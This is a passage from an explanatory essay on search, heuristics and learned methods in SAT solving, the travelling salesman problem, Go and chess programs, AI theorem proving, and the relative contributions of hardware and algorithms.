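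A solver still has to find those 12 variables, and it cannot try all of the about 2 × 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. Backdoors can therefore explain a solver's speed only if its rules for choosing variables tend to select the ones in a backdoor. The evidence for this is weak. According to Singh and colleagues, later studies suggest that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that the size of a formula's backdoor has little to do with how long CDCL takes to solve it.

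Another explanation uses a network that links two variables if they share a clause. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that in industrial formulas, unlike random ones, this network divides clearly into communities, groups with many links inside and few between them. This is plausible for a chip, whose parts communicate through a limited number of wires. A solver could then do most of its reasoning inside one community at a time. The paper also reports that learned clauses tend to link the communities, which blurs the original division.

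Solvers tend to run faster on formulas with clear communities, but communities alone are not enough to make a formula easy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to formulas with good community structure. For example, if thousands of small, easy, unconnected groups of clauses are added to a hard formula, nearly all of the result divides neatly into communities, but a solver still has to deal with the hard part.

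### Short proofs and how to find them

Clause learning has a provable advantage over plain backtracking. When a formula has no solution, a plain backtracking search amounts to a resolution proof that derives a clause again each time the clause is used. CDCL can reuse the clauses it has learned. Some formulas have short proofs that reuse clauses, but without reuse all their proofs are exponentially long.

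Singh and colleagues tried to identify practical formulas with short proofs. They split a formula into a series of chunks and look for a short summary of what the first chunk implies for the rest, then of what that summary and the second chunk imply, and so on until they reach a contradiction. They call this division a proofdoor. If each chunk is simple enough and each clause in a summary depends on only a few clauses in the previous one, the whole formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length. The proof's length is at most proportional to n × 3^(w+s) × k × c, where k is the number of chunks, c is the number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled a chunk is, and s is the number of earlier summary clauses that a new one depends on. If k and c equal n, and w and s equal log₂ n, this is about n^6.2.

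They proved that one practical type of formula meets these conditions. Formulas of this type check that a circuit for adding decimal fractions gives the same result for x + y as for y + x. Earlier measures of how tangled a formula is had wrongly suggested that these formulas would be hard to solve.

The theorem applies to an idealised solver that always makes the right choices, whereas real solvers rely on rules of thumb. Finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even when one exists. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its members have proofs of polynomial length. A complete theory of which formulas are easy may therefore be impossible.

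Vardi complained in 2014 that "we have no understanding" of why the solvers' particular heuristics work so well, or why they fail where they do. Twelve years later, Singh and colleagues are only a little more hopeful: they know of no measure that both fits real formulas and guarantees a short proof or a quick search. Solvers can still be useful without such a measure. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

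### Pigeons and holes

Theory is much better at explaining why solvers fail than why they succeed. Suppose 21 pigeons have to fit into 20 holes with at most one in each, which is impossible. The SAT formula for this problem is tiny by industrial standards. It has 420 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. It also has 21 clauses requiring each pigeon to be in some hole, and 4,200 clauses that each forbid one pair of pigeons from sharing one hole.

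Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. Buss explains in *Proof Complexity* (2021) that when a CDCL solver shows that a formula has no solution, its run mostly amounts to a resolution proof. No choice of variables, restart policy or faster computer can make the run take fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof. Nordström notes in *Proof Complexity Survey with SAT Perspective* (2015) that some tiny formulas are "totally beyond reach" for solvers that handle millions of variables.

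People find the pigeonhole puzzle trivial because they count the pigeons and the holes. A clause can only require that at least one of its alternatives be true, so no single clause can express that 20 holes have room for at most 20 pigeons. A resolution proof instead has to deal with the many ways of distributing the pigeons.

The cutting planes method treats true as 1 and false as 0 and works with inequalities instead of clauses, so it can be used to count. Let x, y and z represent whether each of three pigeons is in a certain hole. No two pigeons can share the hole, so x + y, x + z and y + z are each at most 1. Adding these inequalities and dividing by 2 shows that x + y + z is at most 1.5. The sum is a whole number, so it is at most 1. Similar steps extend this limit to all 21 pigeons. Adding up the 20 holes then gives a total of at most 20, but every pigeon needs a hole, so the total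 must also be at least 21. The number of steps needed to reach this contradiction grows polynomially with the number of pigeons.

Symmetry can also make the problem easier, since the holes are interchangeable. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) uses this symmetry before the solver starts. With five pigeons and four holes, one can number the holes so that pigeon 1 is in hole 4, pigeon 2 is in hole 3 or 4, and pigeon 3 is not in hole 1. The holes in any solution could be renumbered to fit these restrictions, so adding them doesn't change whether a solution exists. Unit propagation then puts pigeon 2 in hole 3, pigeon 3 in hole 2 and pigeon 4 in hole 1. No hole is left for pigeon 5, so the solver proves that the formula has no solution without making any choices.

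Anders and colleagues tested this and two related techniques with CaDiCaL on 5,344 formulas from past competitions. A second of preparation was enough to solve 67 formulas on which CaDiCaL alone had run out of time after 5,000 seconds. The techniques made little difference to most formulas, and the average time fell only from 1,608 to 1,505 seconds. On 137 formulas that researchers had designed to be highly symmetrical, it fell from 3,139 to 1,250 seconds. In *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (2026), Anders, Codel and Heule describe an improved version that repeats the process because each round of simplification can expose new symmetries. The winner of the main contest in 2026 combined their program, satsuma, with the solver Kissat.

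Each remedy has its own limits. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that some formulas need exponentially long proofs even with cutting planes. Most theorists expect such formulas to exist for every method of proof, though nobody has proved this in general.

### The shortest tour of 85,900 cities

Cutting planes have had their most famous success with the travelling salesman problem. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues proved that a tour of 85,900 points, which a laser had to visit on a chip, was the shortest possible. There are about 10^386,521 possible tours, and even Bellman's dynamic programming would need more than 10^25,000 steps.

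George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson first used the method in 1954 on a 49-city tour. It begins with an easier problem. Each road between two cities gets a number, 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if not. The numbers for the roads at each city must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves every city once. If fractions are allowed, the simplex method can quickly find the shortest total length. The solution may not be a real tour, but no tour can be shorter than this total.

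Suppose six cities form two groups of three, with cities 1 km apart within a group and 10 km apart between groups. The solution to the easier problem is two separate triangles totalling 6 km, which is not a single tour. Every tour has to pass between the groups at least twice, so one adds the rule that the numbers on the roads between them must add up to at least 2. This rule is called a cutting plane because it cuts off the false solution without excluding any tour. The minimum rises to 24 km, and a tour of exactly this length exists, so no tour can be shorter.

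The number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of cities, but the program adds only the ones that its current solution breaks. When it can't find any more useful rules, it picks a road and considers separately the tours that use it and the tours that don't, adding further cutting planes for each. If the minimum for a branch is no shorter than the best tour already found, the program drops the branch. This method is called branch and bound, and its pruning is safe for the same reason as in A*.

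A heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun had already found the shortest tour of the 85,900 points in 2004. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

Size is as poor a guide to difficulty for the traveling salesman problem as it is for SAT. In 2018 Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a 200-city problem that took Concorde, the program used for the 85,900-point proof, several days to solve, more than a million times as long as an ordinary problem of that size.

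## Learned heuristics, from game programs to theorem provers

People wrote most of the rules that SAT solvers, Deep Blue and the travelling salesman programs use to decide what to examine first. Lighthill objected in 1973 that such rules are human knowledge in another form, so every new subject needs new ones. Since 2016, programs have learned such rules from examples or from their own practice. The method first succeeded in Go, then in chess, and by 2026 programs using it were settling open problems in mathematics.

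### AlphaGo's two networks

Alpha-beta suits chess partly because counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go has no such measure, because every stone is worth the same and whether a group survives may depend on a fight many moves later. In 2006 Rémi Coulom wrote a program that partly overcame this problem by playing each position out many times with mostly random moves and counting the wins. It gave more of these trials to moves that had done well so far. Coulom called the method Monte Carlo tree search, and it raised Go programs to the level of strong amateurs.

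AlphaGo, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in January 2016, kept the tree search and added neural networks. Its policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. For each position, training adjusted the weights to make the expert's move slightly more probable. On games outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier programs.

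The value network takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them instead of learning to evaluate positions, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result. DeepMind then had AlphaGo play about 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each.

The policy network makes the search narrower. Following all 250 or so moves for six plies leads to about 2.4 × 10^14 positions, while following only five per turn leads to 15,625. The value network makes the search shallower, because the program can estimate the result there instead of playing on to the end of the game. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of one quick playout. Unlike alpha-beta's cuts, these reductions don't guarantee the same result as a full search. If the policy network gives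 the winning move a probability close to zero, the program may never examine it.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. Against Fan it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### One cycle of the search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor of 2017, has a single network with both outputs. Its search consists of many short cycles, each of which starts at the current position and picks the move a with the highest value of

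Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the cycles that have tried move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the policy output gives the move, N(a) is the number of cycles that have tried it, and N is the total number of cycles. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The table shows an invented position after 100 cycles, with c equal to 1.

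| Move | P(a) | N(a) | Q(a) | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 72 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.30 | 23 | 0.05 | 0.125 | **0.175** |
| C | 0.19 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.317 | 0.117 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Move A has the best average, but the program has already tried it 72 times, so it picks B. It plays B on an internal board, applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, and continues until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. The network evaluates that position once, producing move probabilities and a value. The program stores the probabilities for later cycles and uses the value, say 0.53 in its favor, to update the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. B's average rises to (23 × 0.05 + 0.53) / 24, or 0.07, and the next cycle begins.

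If the other averages stay about the same, the search first tries D after a little over 200 cycles. It would first try a move with a probability of 0.1% after about 11,000. AlphaZero ran 800 cycles for each move during training, so a bad policy output could keep it from trying a good move at all.

### Learning from self-play

The search corrects the network's probabilities. In the example, the network gave A a probability of 50%, but after 100 cycles A had received 72% of the visits. AlphaZero's training program therefore uses the shares of visits as the target for the policy output. The target for the value output is the final result of the game. A better network improves the next search, which then supplies better targets. During these practice games, the program also mixes random noise into the starting probabilities so that it occasionally tries moves like D.

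AlphaGo Zero, the version for Go alone, learned without human games, starting from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 with search. It still needed search to play at this level. Its network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, a little below the version that beat Fan. On this scale, the network alone could expect to score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

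### Chess with a thousandth of the positions

To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

| Program | Positions examined | How it judges a position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 200 million a second | hand-written rules on special chips |
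| Stockfish, in the AlphaZero match | about 60 million a second | hand-written rules |
| AlphaZero | about 60,000 a second | large neural network |
| DeepMind's transformer, 2024 | each legal move once, about 35 a turn | larger neural network |

AlphaZero evaluated about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but each evaluation by its network took millions of arithmetic operations, so its total computation was not a thousandth of Stockfish's. It ran on four specialised chips, while Stockfish had 44 ordinary processor cores. AlphaZero showed that one slow, accurate evaluation can be worth more than a thousand quick, rough ones. Stockfish's developers drew a similar lesson and in 2020 added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors. By early 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation, though Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search.

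The program in the last row does not look ahead. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million weights. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each of about 15 billion moves. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the legal move with the highest prediction. Against other programs on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

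The network's training depended on a great deal of search, although its play is sometimes taken as proof that chess needs none. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each training move, or about 24 years of computing in all, and the network had stored the results before it played a game. It remained much weaker than Stockfish.

### Proofs as a game for one player

Lean, a proof checker, allows the same method in mathematics. A user builds a proof with commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements still to be proved, and each tactic replaces a goal with simpler ones or removes it. Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. The goals correspond to the position in a game, and the tactics to the moves.

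If the goal is to prove that n^2 + n is even for every whole number n, the induction tactic replaces it with two goals. The first is to prove that 0^2 + 0 is even, and the second is to prove that if k^2 + k is even, then so is (k+1)^2 + (k+1). Since (k+1)^2 + (k+1) = (k^2 + k) + 2(k+1), a tactic for simple algebra can finish the proof.

Theorem proving is harder than Go in some respects. A prover cannot list every possible move, because a tactic may contain any formula. A tactic may also leave several goals that must all be proved, so a single unprovable goal makes that line of proof fail. But a wrong judgement in Go can lose the game, whereas a misleading heuristic in Lean only wastes time, because it cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. The network can therefore suggest steps that may be wrong.

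OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early neural prover that solved school competition problems, two of them adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind's AlphaProof more closely resembles AlphaZero. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and its tree search scores a set of goals by the hardest one. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on its successes, so even faulty translations could be useful for training. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants of each and trained on those before returning to the original.

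At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the programs took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

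By May 2026 a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with complete Lean proofs, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* reports that the system also settled 44 open questions from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

### General models and open problems

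The best-known results of 2026 came from general language models that write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, without searching a tree of tactics. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians thought no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, where the number of such pairs grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above 0, and that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

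A computer search through arrangements of points would have had almost no chance of finding this, because the factor n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10^21. The model instead used number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that few specialists in this kind of geometry know well. Aaronson adds that people had spent most of their effort trying to prove Erdős right, and that the hundreds of problems the model failed to solve get little attention.

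Some of the later proofs needed less invention. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old question about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The proof mostly combined methods that people had already tried, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. OpenAI's prompt allowed up to 64 agents to work in parallel and told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspects that the problem was not so hard and that its reputation for difficulty had kept experts away.

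OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results on sphere packing, error-correcting codes and group theory. The tokens (words or pieces of words) needed to find all ten results would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

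### The Navier–Stokes effort

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found such a breakdown in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer, thinner and faster.

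On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. One of the easier problems was the same question for a fluid without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It encouraged the groups to pursue different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on.

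The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. The Lean proof took another 17 hours. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price, or about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI's executives spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

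The 10,000 agents used brute force only in the loose sense of heavy computation. The finished paper has 166 pages, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. If a page holds 600 tokens, the paper has about 100,000, and the agents wrote enough text for 1.3 million papers of that length. With 100,000 possible tokens in each place, the British Museum algorithm would face 10^500,000 candidates. The agents examined practically none of these, few enough that a company could afford the computation.

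Human work had also narrowed the search. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach of using an outside force, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also pursuing it with the help of language models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says rumours prompted it to start, but denies having seen their work.

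The Lean proof may matter as much as the vortex. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls how tedious such proofs used to be. In a 2005 article cited there, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. At that rate, 166 pages would take more than three years.

### Four thousand problems

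On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This release is better evidence than any single success because OpenAI also reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It produced something publishable on roughly 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving things.

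Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, including the failures makes each result about 11 times as expensive, which is still little for an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so other researchers cannot easily reproduce the success rate.

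One result is a proof that four colours are too few to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Seven are enough, as a pattern of hexagonal tiles shows. The lower limit had always come from finite networks of points. Seven suitably placed points already need four colours, and a 509-point network needs five. Checking every four-colouring of that network one by one would mean 4^509 cases, or about 10^306, but SAT solvers can rule them all out. Researchers then looked for a network that needs six colours and did not find one.

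The new proof relies on the idea of a measurable colouring, in which each colour covers a region with a well-defined area. Kenneth Falconer showed in 1981 that a measurable colouring needs at least five colours, but a non-measurable one might still have needed fewer. OpenAI's proof turns any five-colouring into one that is measurable in a slightly weaker sense, then shows that no such colouring exists, so the answer is six or seven. Gasarch, writing on the blog that carries *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, calls it a clear case where searching had reached its limits.

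Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved in 1951 that if the whole plane needs six colours, so does some finite set of its points, so a network that needs six colours must exist. The new proof does not show how large the set is, and it may be far too large for any program to find.

### A blind spot in Go

A learned heuristic can be excellent on average and badly wrong in particular cases. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat one fixed opponent, KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. Amateurs, however, beat the program easily.

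The attacking program leads KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates such groups as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo's defense improved only slowly with more search, and the attacking program still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million cycles for each move. Search cannot easily correct a network that makes the same mistake at almost every position the search reaches.

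The blind spot probably comes from self-play. Two copies of the same program rarely build such rings, so the training games contain few examples of what happens to them. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three remedies: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. A newly trained attacker could still beat each resulting program, usually with another kind of ring.

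### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested language models on puzzles that can be made larger step by step. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models did well with a few discs, but with about ten they almost always failed, even when the prompt contained the method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

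Alex Lawsen replied within days. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the models could not have solved them. Writing out every move of a large Hanoi puzzle also takes more text than a model is allowed to produce. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. A Spanish team then repeated the tests and partly supported both sides. When given only solvable puzzles, the models managed river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still had trouble at around eight discs when the researchers split the Hanoi task into stages.

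The Hanoi puzzle tests accuracy more than search, since a simple rule gives every move. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing ten discs without a mistake. For 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, the chance is about 10^−456. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error by giving each move to a fresh copy of a small model and letting several copies vote. Those earlier models did collapse when working alone and without tools, but a simple check on each step was enough to prevent it.

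### Where no program can check the answer

AlphaZero and AlphaProof could practise millions of times because the rules of Go or Lean determined exactly whether each attempt succeeded. Progress has been less even where a person has to judge the answer. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark leading models' full written proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most models scored below 5%, although they did well in contests that ask only for a number. But in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in ordinary language that human markers graded.

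The harder challenge then became research problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a test called First Proof, which consisted of ten problems whose solutions they had not published. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) describes the outcome as no threat to mathematicians. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it no longer trusted one answer that it had at first thought probably correct, but considered at least five others likely to be right. Its staff had read the faulty proof and believed it, a mistake that a Lean proof would have prevented.

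Eight months later, checking was still a main concern, though the success rate no longer was. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

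The best measurements of AI in mathematics also favour problems whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems admits only problems of this kind, so that nobody has to read every attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) likewise presents 68 open problems written in Lean. High scores on such tests are weak evidence of ability on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer.

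The difference can be large in software, where programmers can both run automatic tests and review the code themselves. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on AI agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems. All of the solutions had passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may well be lower for the models of late 2026.

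## How much progress came from hardware and how much from better methods

Game programs, SAT solvers and theorem provers improved over decades when computers also became much faster, so their success does not show how much better methods contributed. The most direct test is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Researchers have done this for SAT and, in part, for integer programming. For weather forecasting and language models, they have mostly relied on historical records.

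### Old solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, staged a contest between new SAT solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware. Three solvers from 2016 to 2019 ran on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz processor, while three solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a 2019 server. Every solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number of formulas each group solved on each machine, including the two combinations that were not part of the contest.

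| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old PC did slightly better than the old solvers on the new server, but each group solved 124 formulas in total, counting every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better methods had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

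The bottom right figure makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and solvers. Starting from 53 solved formulas, new hardware alone adds 27 and new solvers alone add 41, but the two together add 138. About half of the improvement therefore needed both. One reason may be that programmers tune solvers for the machines of their own time. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the fewest formulas of the three new solvers on the old PC and the most on the new server.

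Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to illustrate different methods. Knuth's plain backtracking program solved six formulas on the old PC and four on the new server, so it gained nothing from twenty years of hardware progress. His program with clause learning solved 31 on the old PC and 98 on the new server. When Fichte and colleagues added a step that simplifies each formula before the search, plain backtracking solved 45 on the new server.

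These numbers depend on the choice of formulas. Fichte and colleagues took theirs from competitions in 2009 and 2012, long after the old solvers were finished, and avoided newer formulas because many were too large for the old PC.

Integer programming means minimising a quantity under simple constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers, as in the travelling salesman problem. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran commercial solvers from both ends of that period on one modern computer and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the same programs on an 870 MHz PC and on the modern machine.

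| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (fractions allowed) | about 20 | about 9 | about 180 |
| Integer programming | about 20 | about 50 | about 1,000 |

The factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 problems that the old solvers could finish within a day on the modern computer. In the most recent collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, which the new ones solved in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up on those problems is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. Koch and colleagues showed that they could have reported any figure from 37 to more than 8,000 by changing the time limit and the penalty for a failure.

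Most of the gain came from examining fewer branches. On one problem, the old solver examined 687,056 branches and the new one 915, and the new solver on the new machine was 13,700 times faster than the old solver on the old PC. On another, the number of branches fell only from 467,454 to 192,719, and the combined speed-up was 57-fold.

The old solvers needed between two hours and a day for only 14 problems, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. Koch and colleagues also noticed that better methods had begun to reduce the benefit of new hardware. New processors gain speed mainly by handling more branches at once, and better methods leave fewer branches to handle.

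### Steady gains from exponentially more computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected historical records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used to achieve it.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
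| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Exploratory oil drilling at BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points to a chess program's rating, enough to expect a score of about 80% against its earlier version. Steady progress therefore takes exponential growth in computing power, because even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply (a single player's move) deeper takes about six times the work. Weather forecasting has a similar problem, since halving the size of the blocks into which a model divides the atmosphere takes about eight times the computation. The average error of American three-day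 forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees between 1972 and 2017, while the forecasters' computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

The 88% for chess in the third column includes gains from better methods, so it is not hardware's share of the progress. Programs gained computing power and better methods in the same years, and a line fitted to the records counts both kinds of gain as the effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz PC from 1994, with far less computing power than Deep Blue had.

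The estimated gain for each tenfold increase in computing power is more reliable, because engineers have tested it directly. The American weather service, for instance, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve in one hour. The designers of Deep Blue expected about 200 rating points from a tenfold gain in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found. The estimate for oil exploration is the least reliable, because at 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, three such increases would push the success rate above 100%.

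### Exchanging training for search

A learning program can use computing power to train beforehand or to search while it solves a problem. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated them by playing them against one another and against MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly.

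Ten times as much training added about 500 rating points on every board size until play was close to perfect, so a program with twice its opponent's training won about two games in three. Reaching perfect play took about seven times as much training for each step up in board size. On the 9 × 9 board, reaching it took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

Each cell is empty, black or white, so going from 9 × 9 to 10 × 10 multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^19, or about a billion. The training needed grows only sevenfold, but that is still exponential growth in the width of the board. If the trend held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, the same graphics card would need almost 100,000 years. "Perfect" here means only that the best networks matched MoHex over 128 games, which is much weaker evidence than the proofs for checkers and Othello.

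Jones also varied the number of positions that each network searched before a move. A network given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example 10 positions a move instead of 150. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less computing than improving it through training. His eventual explanation was that search has to find a good move only in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in all positions. Extra training is still worthwhile for a program that will play many games, because it is done only once.

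*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, and derives the best network size for a given amount of computing. Such laws let a developer choose the size before training starts, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those that rely on researchers' knowledge of the subject. Building in that knowledge brings quick gains, then a plateau. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

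In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can keep using more computing power, and adds that they must be able to find good approximations. Exhaustive search looks for an exact answer and gains little from extra power, so the summary people sometimes give, "brute force wins", is wrong if brute force means exhaustive search. In the essay, only the chess researchers who lost to Deep Blue use the term "brute force".

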